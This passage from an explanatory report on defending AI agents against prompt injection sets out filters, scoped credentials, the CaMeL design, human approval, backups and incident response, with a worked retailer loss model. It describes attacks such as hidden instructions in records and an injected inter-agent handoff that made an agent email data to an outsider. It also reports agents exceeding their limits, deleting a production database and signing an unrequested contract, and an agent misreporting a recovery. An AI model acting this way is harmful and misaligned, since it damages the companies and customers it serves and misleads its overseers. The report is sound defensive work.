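Better measurements would help settle how far the claim holds in practice. Surapani and colleagues note that the field has no standard benchmark that scores defences by the severity of the authority an attacker can reach. Existing tests mainly count how often a model obeys the attacker, so an agent that leaks one harmless file in half of its runs scores worse than an agent that deletes a company's database in one run out of ten.

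They suggest that a benchmark should separate leaks from irreversible actions and test whether an attack can pass from one agent to another. It should also include attackers who adapt to the defence, and count the legitimate tasks that the defence wrongly blocks. Without that count, a defence that stopped the agent from doing anything would get a perfect score.

To test the claim directly, researchers would need to change only the agent's authority. They could run the same model on the same injected text with each of the retailer's four sets of permissions, then record how often the model obeyed and how much damage followed. If the model obeyed equally often in every setup, differences in damage would come from authority alone. If it obeyed less often as the possible damage grew, researchers could measure how much protection its refusals provided.

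## Limiting the damage and recovering from it

A company can reduce its expected loss from a hijacked agent by making hijackings rarer, limiting what the agent can reach, blocking harmful changes, and making it easier to reverse the changes that get through. These measures can't replace one another, because even a perfect backup can't undo a leak of records and a better filter doesn't reduce the loss from an attack that gets past it.

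### Fewer successful hijackings

Filters are meant to remove injected text before the model reads it, and training is meant to make the model ignore whatever the filters miss. Both tend to work better against fixed attacks than against an attacker who learns from failure. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences with a standard injection, then with injections that another model revised over six rounds, using only each version's success rate as feedback. The table gives the attack success rate for four of the defences, on an agent running the small, older model GPT-4o-mini.

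| Defence | Type | Standard injection | Revised injections |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Filter | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | Filter | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI | Filter | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT | Limits on the agent's actions | 2.6% | 6.4% |

A company that tested PIGuard only with the standard injection would have thought it perfect. The filters also removed harmless text that the agent needed. With PIGuard or ProtectAI, the share of ordinary tasks completed fell by a quarter to a half on every model.

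Against PIGuard, the revised injections also succeeded more often when the user's request was open-ended, in 54 per cent of tasks compared with 17 per cent of fully specified ones. An agent has little left to decide if the user asks it to change an address and states the new one. A request to do everything on an online to-do list lets whoever can edit the list choose the agent's actions. An injection can then pass as an ordinary item on the list and doesn't have to look like a command.

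Newer models resist standard attacks much better than older ones. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran 949 injected tasks on each of five models without added defences. The attacks succeeded 36.1 per cent of the time on GPT-4.1, 1.5 per cent on Claude Fable 5 and never on GPT-5.5. The researchers warn that GPT-5.5 might still fail against stronger, adaptive attacks. Even for the attacks they used, 949 failed attacks are compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.4 per cent. At that rate, an attacker making 100 independent attempts would have a 33 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

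Whether a company can accept such a rate depends on how easily it can reverse the result. Suppose attackers send the retailer's assistant 5,000 injected messages in a year and one in 1,000 works. If the assistant can only label support tickets, staff correct about five labels. If it can export the customer table, the first successful message exposes all 200,000 records.

David C advises against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways, and tells buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. McKerchar, in *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security company Sophos, cites tests by Nasr and colleagues in which human attackers got past all 12 defences. He concludes that companies should assume an attacker will eventually control the model and focus on containing the damage. Sophos has a commercial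 interest in this advice, which includes using the kinds of security software it sells, but the test results support his assumption that an attacker will eventually succeed.

### Smaller reach

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends limiting a credential to one task and a short time, as well as to one customer. At the retailer, a customer might log in and ask to change a delivery address. The website's software would create a token that records the customer, the running agent and the purpose. The agent software would exchange this token for a second credential that gives access only to that customer's orders and expires after ten minutes.

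A stolen key is less useful if it expires quickly. The stolen Cline key still worked eight days after the developers removed the agent that probably exposed it. If it had expired after an hour, it would have stopped working long before then. But expiry does little against a fast attack, and the PocketOS agent took only nine seconds to delete the database.

The agent may not need to hold a credential. McKerchar describes two ways to keep it elsewhere. In the simpler one, the agent writes a web request and a separate program adds the credential before sending it. A hijacked agent can still address the request to the attacker's website, and if the program doesn't check the destination, it will send the credential there. In the stricter design, which he calls a sealed tool, the agent chooses only the tool and a few values, such as an order number. The separate program sets the destination and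 makes the call. This protects the credential, but the agent can no longer use services that nobody has built a tool for. A hijacked agent can still misuse the tool, so the retailer would have to limit what the tool can do.

Test and live systems need separate accounts, so that a credential for one gives no access to the other. At PocketOS, separate accounts would have helped only if the developers had also kept the production token out of the files the agent could read.

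Even a narrow credential is not enough to determine whether a particular call is part of the agent's task. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that processes invoices and notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. The agent might pay to renew it to continue its work. The company may allow payments of that amount to that supplier, but nobody asked the agent to enter into a contract.

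Surapani and colleagues argue that software should therefore check, for every tool call, that the right person authorised this action for this task. When one agent hands work to another, the second should never have more authority than the first. The researchers consider limiting the combined effect of many calls one of the main unsolved problems. A tool that refunds at most £50 per call can still pay out £50,000 over 1,000 calls, so the retailer would also need a daily limit.

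### Withdrawing write access

An agent may need both outside text and write access, but not necessarily at the same time. According to a paper on agent design patterns that Willison quotes, once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must have no way to trigger a consequential action. The software around the model can enforce this by turning off the write tools as soon as it adds outside text to the context. The model can't turn them back on because it doesn't control that setting.

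Applied strictly, this rule would make the retailer's write-access assistant useless, because every customer message is outside text. David C recommends a more flexible rule, which came out of a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. The assistant can change a customer's delivery address when that customer asks, because customers can change their own. It should lose that ability after reading the comments under a help page, because an anonymous commenter can't change any customer's address.

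The context often contains text from several people. The cautious approach is to leave the agent only the permissions they all share, which may be very few. In the Supabase demonstration, the developer's assistant would have dropped to a customer's permissions after reading the support ticket. It could not have opened the table of tokens, but it could not have done much of the developer's work either. The developer would have had to start a new session without the ticket.

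Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends Willison's lethal trifecta to cover changes to data as well as theft. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change data or settings, or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not act on its own. Meta requires human approval or another reliable check. The table shows how the company applies the rule to three hypothetical agents.

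| Agent | What it needs | What the developer restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Public travel assistant | Web pages and the user's private data | A person confirms each booking or payment, and the agent opens only addresses from trusted sources |
| Web research assistant | Web pages and freedom to send requests | The browser has no saved logins and little private data |
| Internal coding agent | Production systems and the ability to change them | A filter admits only text from trusted authors |

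An agent can also switch combinations during a session. For example, it could research a subject on the web without access to private data, then lose its ability to communicate externally before opening internal files. It must not get that ability back, because it may already have been hijacked when it opened the files.

The retailer's write-access assistant has all three properties, so it breaks the rule. But the rule doesn't measure how large the loss would be. An assistant that can read one customer's record and one that can read 200,000 both count as having access to private data. Meta also warns that the rule does not protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges. An agent like the one at PocketOS could follow the rule by reading only trusted text and still delete a production database by mistake.

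### How CaMeL fixes the plan in advance

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, separates untrusted text from decisions about tools within a single task. It develops Willison's earlier idea of splitting an assistant into two models, one that plans the work without seeing untrusted text and another that reads that text but has no tools.

Suppose a recruiter asks an agent to send Julie a summary of the job applicants on Slack. One applicant's record contains a hidden instruction to email everyone's details to an outsider. Going by the description in Peters-Gill and colleagues, CaMeL would handle the task as follows:

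1. The planning model receives the recruiter's request and a description of the tools, but no applicant data. It writes a short program that fetches the records, has them summarised and sends the summary to Julie.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the records and stores them where the planning model can't see them.
3. The second model reads the records and writes the summary. The hidden instruction might distort the summary, but this model can't send an email.
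4. The interpreter keeps track of where each piece of data came from. Before a tool call, it can check the data against a policy, such as a ban on sending private information to people who have no right to read it.
5. The interpreter sends the summary to Julie. The program has no step for sending an email, so the outsider receives nothing.

Agents complete fewer tasks with this protection. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the reduction in the early evaluations as "comparatively modest", but later results look worse. Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective of their ten defences, though it also caused the largest drop in completed tasks on four of five models.

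Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on 112 industrial maintenance tasks in which one agent delegated work to four others. When every agent used CaMeL, the share of completed tasks fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, it fell by an average of 13.4 points.

Most of the failures happened because the planning model had to commit to a program before seeing any data. Suppose the retailer's assistant looks up an order and finds that the parcel has gone back to the depot. An ordinary agent could then decide to contact the courier, but a CaMeL agent could do so only if its program already included that possibility.

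In a separate security test, CaMeL reduced the average share of successful attacks from 12.9 to 0.2 per cent. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so the test showed no security benefit for that model. There is still a case for using it, because its protection doesn't depend on whether the model has learned to resist a particular injection.

The remaining successes came from handoffs between agents. In a demonstration, one CaMeL agent fetched applicant records, another summarised them and a third sent the summary. The second agent pasted the summary, which contained a hidden instruction, into its request to the third. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planning model added a step that emailed the data to an outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by passing instructions and data between agents separately. No attack then succeeded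 in their test, but the share of completed maintenance tasks fell by a further 3.2 percentage points on average.

McKerchar reports that no mainstream agent product, including Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, had adopted this kind of design when he wrote his article. Most companies therefore can't simply turn it on yet.

### What the guarantee leaves out

CaMeL guarantees only that untrusted data can't add new steps to the program around the model. This is compatible with the NCSC's position that developers can only reduce the risk of injection, because that position concerns the model itself. The NCSC's David C cites the CaMeL paper as one of the first major publications on reducing the risk through design.

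The guarantee does not cover several kinds of harm. Untrusted data can still determine which of the planned steps the agent takes. If the program issues a refund whenever a customer reports a damaged parcel, a dishonest customer can get a refund by making a false report. The model that reads untrusted text can also produce a false summary, and a person may act on it, just as they might act on a hijacked chatbot's answer.

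An attacker may also be able to influence the data used in a permitted step, such as the address the agent sends a file to. The interpreter can block this only if somebody has written a suitable policy. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested without such policies, so their results don't measure how well the policies work or how many more tasks they would block.

The interpreter may also contain errors. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite work by Garby and colleagues showing that it can label a value as trusted when that value depends on untrusted data. The guarantee also doesn't cover mistakes in the plan. If the planning model misinterprets a request and writes a program that deletes the wrong table, the interpreter has no injected step to stop.

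David C's conclusion therefore still applies to the system as a whole. He writes that if a company can't tolerate the remaining risk, the task may not be a good use for a language model.

### Human approval

An approval step requires a person to authorize an agent's proposed action before it takes effect. OpenAI suggests that companies identify the most serious action an agent can complete before it needs another independent decision. If the retailer's assistant can draft refunds but an employee has to release them, a hijacked assistant can't pay out money on its own. However, the approval step doesn't protect any data the assistant has already read.

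The employee approving a refund needs to see the amount, the recipient and the account affected. These details should come from the tool call itself, because a hijacked model could describe a fraudulent refund as a routine one. McKerchar adds that each approval should be valid for only one specific request, so that an agent can't reuse it or fake a click on an "OK" button. Even a simple approval message with a unique code would help.

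People become careless when they have to approve too many requests. Suppose the retailer's assistant proposes 600 changes a day and an employee spends 30 seconds on each. The employee would spend five hours checking mostly harmless changes, and a fraudulent one could easily slip through. If the employee sees only the six most serious changes, they can spend five minutes on each and finish in half an hour.

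McKerchar therefore recommends automatic approval for safe, frequent actions and human approval for rare, irreversible ones. An attacker could respond by splitting a large theft into many small refunds, so the total amount approved automatically also needs a limit. Human approval takes time and requires someone to be available, and Meta acknowledges that it is a poor fit for agents that work in the background.

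Changes to the agent's own tools and permissions should always need approval. Otherwise an attacker could use one hijacked session to give the agent more authority in every later one. McKerchar suggests letting the agent propose such changes as edits to a settings file, which take effect only after a person reviews them.

### Undo windows, backups and logs

With an undo window, software hides deleted data immediately but erases it only after a set time. Railway now waits 48 hours when a customer deletes a volume. This works if staff notice the deletion in time and the agent can't end the delay early. A company can also delay other actions that it couldn't otherwise reverse. If the retailer held large refunds for a day, staff could cancel the fraudulent ones.

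Undo windows are of little use against quiet alterations, which staff may not discover for weeks. For these, the retailer needs backups that go back further than the longest that a change is likely to go unnoticed, such as one copy a month kept for a year.

The backups also have to be beyond the agent's reach. At PocketOS, the agent could reach the ordinary ones. The retailer could keep its copies in an account at another company and store none of that account's credentials in its own cloud account. A backup program in the other account could fetch the data with read-only access, so no credential in the retailer's cloud account could change or delete a copy. Many storage services can also lock a copy until a chosen date, which gives some protection if an attacker steals an administrator's password.

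A backup is also another complete set of customer records that somebody could steal, so the retailer should encrypt it and strictly limit who can read it. Staff need to practise restoring it, since an untested backup may turn out to be incomplete.

Logs need the same separation, because an agent that can edit its logs can hide what it did. The agent's software should send each entry to a system that accepts new entries but doesn't let the agent change old ones. OpenAI recommends recording at least who started the task, which agent carried it out, what each tool call did and where, who approved it, and what changed. For database changes, the retailer should also record the old value and the conversation that led to the change.

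David C suggests companies may need to log the model's full input and output. He also recommends investigating failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several attempts and the early failures may reveal the attack. But full logs can contain a lot of private information. OpenAI prefers to keep references and records of decisions and to store as little of the content as possible. The retailer could compromise by keeping full conversations for a few weeks and records of changes for much longer.

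### Responding to a hijacked database agent

Suppose the retailer's staff discover that somebody has hijacked the write-access assistant. The order of their steps matters, because a step taken too early can destroy evidence or expose the restored data to the same attack.

1. **Stop the agent.** It can alter thousands of records in seconds, so staff should stop it before trying to understand the attack. They should also cancel any tasks it has queued.
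2. **Revoke its credentials.** Another service may still accept the agent's token after the agent has stopped. Staff should also replace any other keys the agent could read, then check that the old ones no longer work.
3. **Preserve the logs.** Staff should copy the logs, the conversations and the agent's memory before they rebuild any machine, because rebuilding it could erase the evidence.
4. **Search for what the attacker left behind.** A hidden account, a scheduled job or an instruction in a customer record could damage the restored database all over again.
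5. **Restore the data.** The logs show when the first harmful change happened, so staff can choose a backup from before then. They should load it into a separate database to avoid overwriting legitimate orders that arrived later.
6. **Check the restored data.** Staff should compare it with payment records and confirmation emails, and look for planted instructions. The attacker may have added these before the backup was made.

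OpenAI treats stopping an agent and revoking its access as separate operations because neither guarantees the other. Revoking a credential may not interrupt work that has already begun. Staff also need to check that the old credentials no longer work, because someone may have revoked the wrong one, as Cline's developers did.

Staff will be under pressure to restore the data before they finish searching, because the retailer takes 500 orders an hour. Some could reopen the shop on a new database, with new credentials and without the assistant, while others continue the search. That carries some risk if the attacker left something in the website's code, but the assistant in this setup could change only the database.

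Investigators should rely on the logs rather than the assistant's account, which may be wrong, as the Replit agent was about recovery. OpenAI suggests that other agents can help reconstruct events but leaves serious or unclear cases to people. Any agent that reads the logs will also read the attacker's text, so it should not have write access.

OpenAI recommends that companies practise their response before giving an agent broad autonomy. A drill might show that nobody on the night shift can revoke the database credential.

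Recovering from a hijacked text-only chatbot is much simpler than recovering from a hijacked agent with write access, because staff have no credentials to revoke and no database to restore. They end the conversation, delete any poisoned page or saved chat, and contact customers who may have received false answers. The technical work might take minutes, but compensating customers who acted on a false answer could take much longer.

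### Recalculating the retailer's losses

Two of these measures would affect the retailer's losses very differently. One is a credential limited to the logged-in customer's record and one open order. The other replaces the daily outside copy with an hourly backup that the retailer's cloud account can't delete. The table gives the worst-case loss from a single hijacking, using the earlier figures of £4 per disclosed record, £40 per altered order and £15 per lost order.

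| Setup | Original loss | With limited credential | With protected hourly backup | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | £4 | £4 | £4 | £4 |
| Read access | £800,000 | £4 | £800,000 | £4 |
| Write access | £920,000 | £44 | £920,000 | £44 |
| Cloud control | £1,100,000 | £1,100,000 | £927,500 | £927,500 |

When the agent has write access, the limited credential reduces the loss to one disclosed record and one altered order. It doesn't help in the cloud setup, because an attacker who controls the cloud account can bypass the database's rules by copying the disk that holds the data.

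The protected backup helps only in the cloud setup, where it cuts lost orders from 12,000 to 500 and saves £172,500. The remaining loss is £7,500 more than the original loss with write access, because the write-access estimate left out the cost of reconstructing an hour's orders. To reduce the loss much further, the retailer would have to take the cloud credentials away from the assistant, which doesn't need them to answer customers.

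A better filter would reduce the expected loss far less than the limited credential would. With write access and 100 attempts that each have a 1 per cent chance of success, the original expected loss was about £583,000. A filter that halved the success rate would reduce it to about £363,000. With the limited credential and no new filter, the 100 attempts would succeed once on average, at a cost of £44.

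A single planted instruction could still hijack many conversations. Suppose the assistant handles 2,000 conversations a day, each includes a poisoned comment from a help page, and the assistant obeys the comment half the time. If staff noticed after six hours, the attacker would have hijacked 250 conversations and the retailer would have lost £11,000. After 30 days, the totals would be 30,000 conversations and £1.32 million. The retailer could limit the number of altered orders, even before anyone discovered the comment, by capping the changes the assistant can make each day.
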